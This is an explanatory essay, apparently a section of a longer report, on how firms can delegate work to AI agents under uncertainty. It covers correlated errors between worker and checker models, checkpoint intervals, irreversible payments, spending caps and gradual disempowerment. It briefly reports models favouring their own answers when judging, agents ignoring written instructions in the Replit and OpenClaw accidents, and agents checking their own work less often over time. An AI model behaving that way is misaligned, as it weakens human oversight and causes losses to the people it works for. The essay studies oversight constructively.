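Whether an AI checker is good enough for the firm's machine parts depends on whether failures are independent or shared. Suppose the check costs almost nothing, while a mistake costs $50 to fix if the checker catches it and $50,000 if it gets through. Mistakes would cost an average of $5.50 per order if failures were independent and $104 if a fifth of them were shared, compared with $60 of the buyer's time to place the order by hand.

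Adding more checkers wouldn't help if the same causes affected all of them, because errors in 0.2% of orders would still get through. Better models would help, but less than the firm might expect. If the worker and checker each failed on 0.1% of orders, and a fifth of those failures were still shared, both would fail on about 200 orders in a million, compared with one if their failures were independent.

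Software engineers faced the same problem when they proposed running several separately written programs together and combining their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

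The researchers then ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and all but four succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made similar mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs, and every shared fault that the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

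A second program would still have been very useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two programs chosen at random failed together about 13 times in a million tests, 36 times as often as if their failures were independent. But a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, so comparing its results with another program's would have exposed at least 98% of its failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They studied versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that N-version systems can bring useful gains even when failures aren't independent.

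### Evidence from AI models

AI models share far more of their errors than those programs did. A model may be especially likely to miss its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how well models check answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between questions and between models.

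Not every model favours its own work, though. In the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. GPT's code was right more often, so both preferences had some basis.

The largest study of errors shared by different models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used multiple-choice questions, which show whether two models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

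Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. If a firm relies on one model to check another, the checker will still miss the mistakes they share. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

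They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

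similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and the judges favoured models similar to themselves even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

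Both studies measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and their models are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models at choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the main set of questions, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the correction for repeated test runs, the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

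When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote often missed the right answer because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong option.

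Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. The correlations between pairs implied that every model would be wrong on 2.3% of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%, and no vote could have solved those problems. But the result depends on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

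### What reduces the overlap

The table shows the average correlation between a worker's errors and a checker's errors in three 2026 studies. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities and measured how far off the estimates were. Chen's figures come from 15 models answering questions on several subjects. Hossain and colleagues' figures come from the main question set in their judging task.

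| Worker | Checker | Error correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Another run of the same model | 0.73 to 0.91 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |
| Small model | A different small model | 0.37 to 0.60 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |
| Any of 15 models | Another model from the same provider | 0.53 | Chen |
| Any of 15 models | A model from a different provider | 0.46 | Chen |
| Leading model | Another leading model from the same company | 0.40 | Hossain and colleagues |
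| Leading model | A leading model from a different company | 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Leading model | A weaker model with open weights | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

Using a different model instead of rerunning the same one cut the correlation by between a third and a half. Choosing the different model from another company made little or no further difference. Kim, Garg and colleagues similarly found that, other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies.

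The weaker models in the table have much less in common with the leading ones, partly because they make many mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues' averages imply that a second leading model would disagree with about 52% of a leading model's wrong decisions, far below the 89% expected if their errors were independent. A weaker model would disagree with about 57% of them, but it would also disagree with a third of the right decisions, compared with 6% for the second leading model, and someone would have to look into those false alarms. The weaker model may still be the better checker for machine parts, where a missed mistake costs $50,000, but not for stationery.

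Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues found no less overlap between judges given different styles of prompt than between judges given the same style. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, however, much of the agreement came from shared overconfidence, and telling models to look for bugs reduced it. Three models forecasting whether code would work originally agreed on 87% of forecasts, and 13% of those agreements were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44%, and 38% of those agreements were right.

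None of these changes helps when the worker and checker rely on the same wrong information. If both look up a supplier's bank details in an outdated file, even a better checker will confirm the wrong account. The firm would have to give the checker a separate source, such as details confirmed with the supplier by phone.

### Why a model can't see the overlap from one task

Correlation between errors is a pattern across many tasks. Measuring it requires the right answers to those tasks and a record of which ones each copy or model got wrong. An agent working on a single order has neither. It may have learned from its training that AI models tend to share errors, but it can't tell from that whether this order is one they would all get wrong.

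The agent couldn't detect its error by consulting copies of itself either. Suppose it has to estimate how many days a part will take to arrive, and the right answer is 60. Ten copies might answer 19, 22, 20 and so on. These answers would scatter around 20 like independent guesses, and nothing about them would show that 20 is far too low.

The study of small models found this pattern. On any one question, the runs' deviations from their average answer were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). The much higher correlations in the table appeared only when the researchers compared the answers with the truth over many questions. At those higher correlations, ten runs of one model are worth only 1.1 to 1.3 independent opinions, and ten different small models would be worth 1.6 to 2.3.

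A copy can still catch random slips like agent B's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52%, so a second review can find problems the first missed. Disagreement between copies is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Gemini 4 Argon wrongly split the $40,000 among the business partners in all eight attempts, so a vote among those attempts would have unanimously approved the wrong payments.

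## How should work be handed over when the failure rate is unknown?

A firm often has to decide what to delegate before anyone knows how often an AI agent fails badly. The firm can still limit how much the agent does before the next check, and work out how much it could lose by then. Both depend largely on things the firm controls, such as how large a payment the agent can make and whether there is a backup.

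How a firm should hand over work depends partly on whether it can undo a mistake. If an AI agent makes a mistake while closing the month's accounts in a copy of the ledger, the firm loses only the time it takes to redo the work, but if the agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm may never get the money back.

### How often to check reversible work

Suppose the agent makes silent errors in the copy of the ledger, one every M hours on average. Every t hours, an accountant checks the work and saves it if it is right. If it is wrong, the agent redoes everything since the last saved version. A check costs C, and redoing an hour of work costs g.

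Checking costs C/t per hour. When t is much shorter than M, the chance of an error between two checks is about t/M, and redoing the work then costs gt. That averages gt²/M per interval, or gt/M per hour, so the total cost per hour is about

C/t + gt/M

More frequent checks raise the first part and lower the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

t = √(CM/g)

Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours makes an error every 17.3 hours on average (12 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If a check costs $20 and redoing an hour of work costs $60, the best interval between checks is about 2.4 hours.

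| Time between checks | Checking, per hour | Redoing work, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $20.00 | $3.47 | $23.47 |
| 2.4 hours | $8.33 | $8.32 | $16.65 |
| 6 hours | $3.33 | $20.80 | $24.13 |
| 12 hours | $1.67 | $41.59 | $43.26 |

The formula is least accurate for long intervals, because the agent can fail again when it redoes the work. With repeat failures included, checking only after 12 hours would cost about $63 an hour, compared with $18.50 for checking every 2.4 hours.

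These are hours of human working time. METR points out that agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might do 2.4 hours' worth of work in a few minutes. The firm should therefore schedule checks by the amount of work done rather than by elapsed time.

The formula comes from research on supercomputers, where a long calculation can go wrong without warning, which is called a silent error. In *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014) derived a version that also covers crashes. A crash stops the work at once, so it wastes half an interval on average. After a silent error, the computer carries on until the next check, so it wastes the whole interval. If the agent's errors were all crashes, the best interval in the example would be 3.4 hours instead of 2.4.

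A rough estimate of M is good enough. If the firm thinks errors are four times rarer than they are, it will check half as often as it should, but its cost per hour will be only about 25% above the minimum.

The formula assumes a constant hazard rate. If the risk rises as the agent's record fills with mistakes, the firm should check sooner. It also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which isn't true of an agent that always gets foreign-currency entries wrong.

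The least realistic assumption is that a check catches every error. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, consider perfect checks very difficult to build, if they are possible at all. When a check misses an error, the saved version contains it. They therefore keep at least two saved versions. They assume that every error becomes detectable after a known amount of further work, as it spreads through the calculation. If the checks are suitably spaced, a check that finds no error confirms the *previous* saved version, and the computer returns to that version if a later check finds an error.

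An error in the firm's accounts may not spread like this. If the agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, the first sign could be a complaint a month later, so the firm would need saved versions that go back at least that far. Saving more often doesn't help if the firm keeps the same number of versions. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) calculated the risk of having no clean version to return to in a ten-day computation that kept its last three versions. With a save every 100 minutes, the risk was one in 2,617. When each save took a tenth of the time, the most efficient schedule was to save about every 35 minutes, and the risk rose to about one in two because the three versions covered less time.

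### Checks in practice

Experiments with agents support checking before the end, though the gains are smaller than in the example. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. In one condition, people could check only when the agent had finished. In the other, the agent also paused at points calculated with a mathematical model to minimise the total time. The pauses cut the time per task by about 14%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

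The best interval also varies from task to task. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test in which an automated monitor inspected a coding agent's work at fixed intervals. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor, it succeeded 24% of the time with an inspection every three steps and 14% with one every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved without a monitor, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. Frequent inspections helped only with the tasks that were going badly, and the firm might not be able to identify those in advance.

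Adding checks can also make each one less reliable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less carefully when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, didn't watch them work and reviewed the result at the end. Reviewing was fairly easy for simple tasks, but on longer ones, quick scans missed subtle errors.

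The firm shouldn't leave the schedule to the agent either. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), agents working through a series of tasks checked their work on 83% of the first ten and 68% of the later ones, although their share of wrong or missing answers hardly changed (31% and 29%).

### Actions that nobody can undo

The checkpoint formula measures an error by the cost of redoing work, so it doesn't apply to irreversible mistakes. Suppose the agent also makes a mistake that costs L and that nobody can undo, once every N hours on average. The cost per hour becomes

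C/t + gt/M + L/N

The last part doesn't depend on t. If the agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account and the bank can't recall it, the firm loses the money whether the accountant notices in ten minutes or next week. Checking afterwards can only stop the agent from doing it again, so someone has to check before the payment goes out to prevent the loss.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make the same point about messages and changes to records. They write that a check after one of these "records consent too late". They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, for clear descriptions of controls. Forty described the agent's tools and 37 described how the system records its actions, but only six made clear where the agent stops for a check and only two explained how to recover from a mistake. The sample isn't representative, and developers may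 have controls that they don't describe. Still, a firm may have to ask its supplier where the agent stops for a check.

Checking every irreversible action needn't slow an agent much if such actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company's model Claude classed only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, someone would have to approve about one action in 125.

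The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that pays invoices. Nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version of a file is usually easy. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one. Claude could see only the context of each action, so it may have misjudged some of them.

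Claude also judged that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

People also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules requiring approval of every action.

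That argument is reasonable for reversible work, although Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. But a user can't interrupt an irreversible action that takes less than a second. 750 sessions without a disaster don't justify much trust either, since by the rule of three they only rule out a disaster rate above one in 250. In another analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Decisions about how to do it include which commands to run, such as one that deletes a database.

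### Limits that work at any failure rate

The firm can limit its losses without knowing how often the agent fails, most simply by restricting what the agent can do. If it has no permission to delete records, it can't delete them by mistake. The bank's systems or the software around the agent have to enforce this limit, because an agent can lose or ignore a written instruction, as the Replit and OpenClaw accidents showed.

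When the agent has permission to pay, spending caps limit how much it can lose. If the bank refuses any payment over $500 and any that would take the day's total above $10,000, the firm loses at most $10,000 a day, even if every payment is wrong. The firm needs the daily cap as well as the cap on single payments because an agent that repeats a mistake could make hundreds of $500 payments.

The total loss also depends on how long it takes someone to notice. If an accountant compares the payments with a separate record every morning, the firm can lose one day's limit. If the first sign is a supplier's complaint after 20 working days, it can lose $200,000. Noticing in half the time reduces the possible loss as much as halving the daily limit, without delaying legitimate payments.

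Backups protect data if the agent can't change or delete them, but they can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. The firm can delay those actions instead. If the agent's payments wait until the next afternoon, the accountant has a day to cancel a wrong one. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments in that time, and it doesn't suit work that has to happen immediately.

Some losses can't be capped in advance. If an agent emails one customer's medical history to another, a spending limit won't reduce the harm. Each cap also limits only one firm's losses. If 10,000 firms each limit the same agent to $10,000 a day, one faulty update could still cost them a total of $100 million in a day.

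The firm can raise its limits gradually as evidence builds up. Suppose it will accept an average loss of up to $5 per order from severe failures, and it can lose no more on an order than the order's price. After n checked orders without a severe failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the firm can let the agent place orders of up to 5n/3 dollars on its own.

| Checked orders with no severe failure | Upper bound on the severe failure rate | Largest order the agent may place alone |
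|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $500 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 |

This wouldn't work for the machine parts, because a cheap part can stop the production line, at a cost of $50,000. It also works only if large orders are like small ones, which may not be true if the small ones are all for stationery. Unchecked orders shouldn't count towards the total, since nobody knows whether they were right.

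### Asking the AI whether to delegate

A manager might ask the agent whether it should take over the invoices. The agent can give bad advice without being dishonest or wanting more power. Suppose it paid 990 of 1,000 test invoices correctly, and each of the ten mistakes cost $5 to fix. Delegating saves $5 of a clerk's time per invoice, or $4.95 after subtracting the average cost of fixing mistakes. An agent that reports its 99% success rate and recommends delegation is telling the truth and trying to save its user money.

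But if one invoice in 1,000 loses $50,000, the firm loses about $45 per invoice by following this advice. A test of 1,000 invoices could easily contain no such failure. Delegation pays only if severe failures affect fewer than about one invoice in 10,000, and the firm would need about 30,000 clean invoices to show that. The agent's mistake was to treat a good average as an answer to the manager's question. A better answer might be:

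> In tests, I paid 990 of 1,000 invoices correctly. None of the ten mistakes was severe, but severe mistakes could still affect as many as one invoice in 330. The tests covered only domestic suppliers and the current version of the model. I wouldn't notice if your supplier file contained an outdated bank account, and another copy of me probably wouldn't either. I suggest that I pay invoices up to $500 and that someone confirm the bank account before any larger payment.

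This gives the average, an upper bound on severe failures, the test conditions and a kind of error the agent would miss. It also uses the bound to set a limit. If the agent can lose no more than $500 at a time, then even at the highest failure rate consistent with the test, severe failures cost at most about $1.50 per invoice on average, so the firm still saves money. If the agent only listed everything that could go wrong, the manager would have no way to decide.

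Even an estimate of average capability may need a range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. An adviser that quoted only the central estimate would make it look much more precise than it is.

The numbers in the better answer should come from test records, which the manager can ask to see, and not from the agent's own estimate. The agent can't work out for itself which errors it would miss, but its developer can tell it which kinds it has missed before.

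### When delegation becomes hard to reverse

At first, a firm that regrets delegating can give the work back to its buyer. A few years later, the buyer may have left and nobody may remember which suppliers are unreliable. The firm can then no longer place an order by hand for $60, and it may keep using an agent it wouldn't choose today.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many such decisions could together cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI seeks power. Each firm or government hands over work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the next handover more likely.

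Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have a reason to serve people's interests because they now depend on people for taxes and labour, and that this reason would weaken if AI did most of the work. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. People's loss of influence in one area could also speed up losses in another, since firms that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be "effectively irreversible" even if each AI system did what its users asked.

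This argument is about where incentives could lead, not what has already happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for much of the work, people would keep more of their influence.

However, competition can weaken checks even without further progress, because rare failures take a long time to show up. Suppose one order in 10,000 would lose $500,000, and a $20 check on each order would prevent the loss. A firm that skips the check on 5,000 orders a year saves $100,000 a year but loses an average of $250,000. Yet 61% of firms that skipped these checks would have no loss in the first year, and 37% would have none in two years. Until a loss occurred, they would look better run than competitors that kept checking.

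A single firm can keep its decision to delegate reversible fairly cheaply. Having the buyer place one order in 20 by hand adds about $3 to the average cost of an order. In return, the firm keeps someone who knows the work and gets a current human error rate to compare with the agent's. This doesn't protect the rest of the economy, and a competitor that saves the $3 will have slightly lower costs.

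### Delegating early or waiting

Waiting until the failure rate is known can be expensive. If the buyer's time costs $60 per order and checking the agent's order costs $20, the firm saves up to $40 on each order it delegates with a check. If it bought by hand until someone else had tested the agent on 6,000 orders, it would give up as much as $240,000 in savings. The people who do the work in the meantime make mistakes too. The case for delegating is stronger when the alternative is no help at all. In the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues, every AI system did better than giving no advice.

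Some failures also appear only in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents can combine actions in more ways than anyone can list, so testing before release can't cover them all. The paper concludes from this that people need to supervise agents while they work, since reviewing only the output also misses errors. The need to learn from use therefore supports delegating with checks more than delegating without them, because an unchecked agent may produce thousands of results without anyone learning how many were wrong.

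Waiting makes the most sense when one failure could outweigh everything the firm would gain or learn from delegating. The firm can still delegate next year, when it may have a better agent and more evidence, but it can't undo the loss of a database. While it waits, it can also learn from other firms' accidents that become public. Waiting is less useful if nobody collects evidence in the meantime, since the firm will face the same uncertainty a year later.

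The two sides disagree most about urgent work. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal to make agents the first to respond when a computer system fails. Tane has founded a company based on this idea. The agent would fix what it could and call a person only if it got stuck. This could shorten many outages and spare engineers from being woken at night.

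Hochstein expects giving repairs to an AI agent to work in many cases, but he worries that an agent could make a complicated failure worse while trying to fix it. Engineers would then arrive late, face a harder problem and might have to stop the agent from interfering with their repairs. This is a prediction, and he doesn't estimate how often it would happen. A firm could reduce the risk by letting the agent investigate freely but make only reversible changes, and by having the system call an engineer after the first failed repair.

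Human approval doesn't suit every task either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that an agent's actions may be impossible to undo. A firm should therefore look first for ways to make the work reversible or limit the losses. The table applies this to some of the firm's tasks.

| Task | Possible loss before someone notices | What to do while the failure rate is unknown |
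|---|---|---|
| Ordering stationery | A few hundred dollars per order | Let the agent order alone, with a daily cap |
| Closing the accounts in a copy of the ledger | A few hours of work | Let the agent work, with a check every few hours' worth |
| Ordering machine parts | $50,000 per order | Have the agent prepare orders for a buyer to approve |
| Deleting the only copy of a record | The record | Leave it to a person, after making a backup |

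Many jobs combine reversible and irreversible steps. An agent can match invoices, draft payments and look for missing approvals without putting money at risk, and only the final transfer can't be undone. A firm can delegate the preparation immediately and keep control of the transfer until it has enough evidence to raise the agent's limit.
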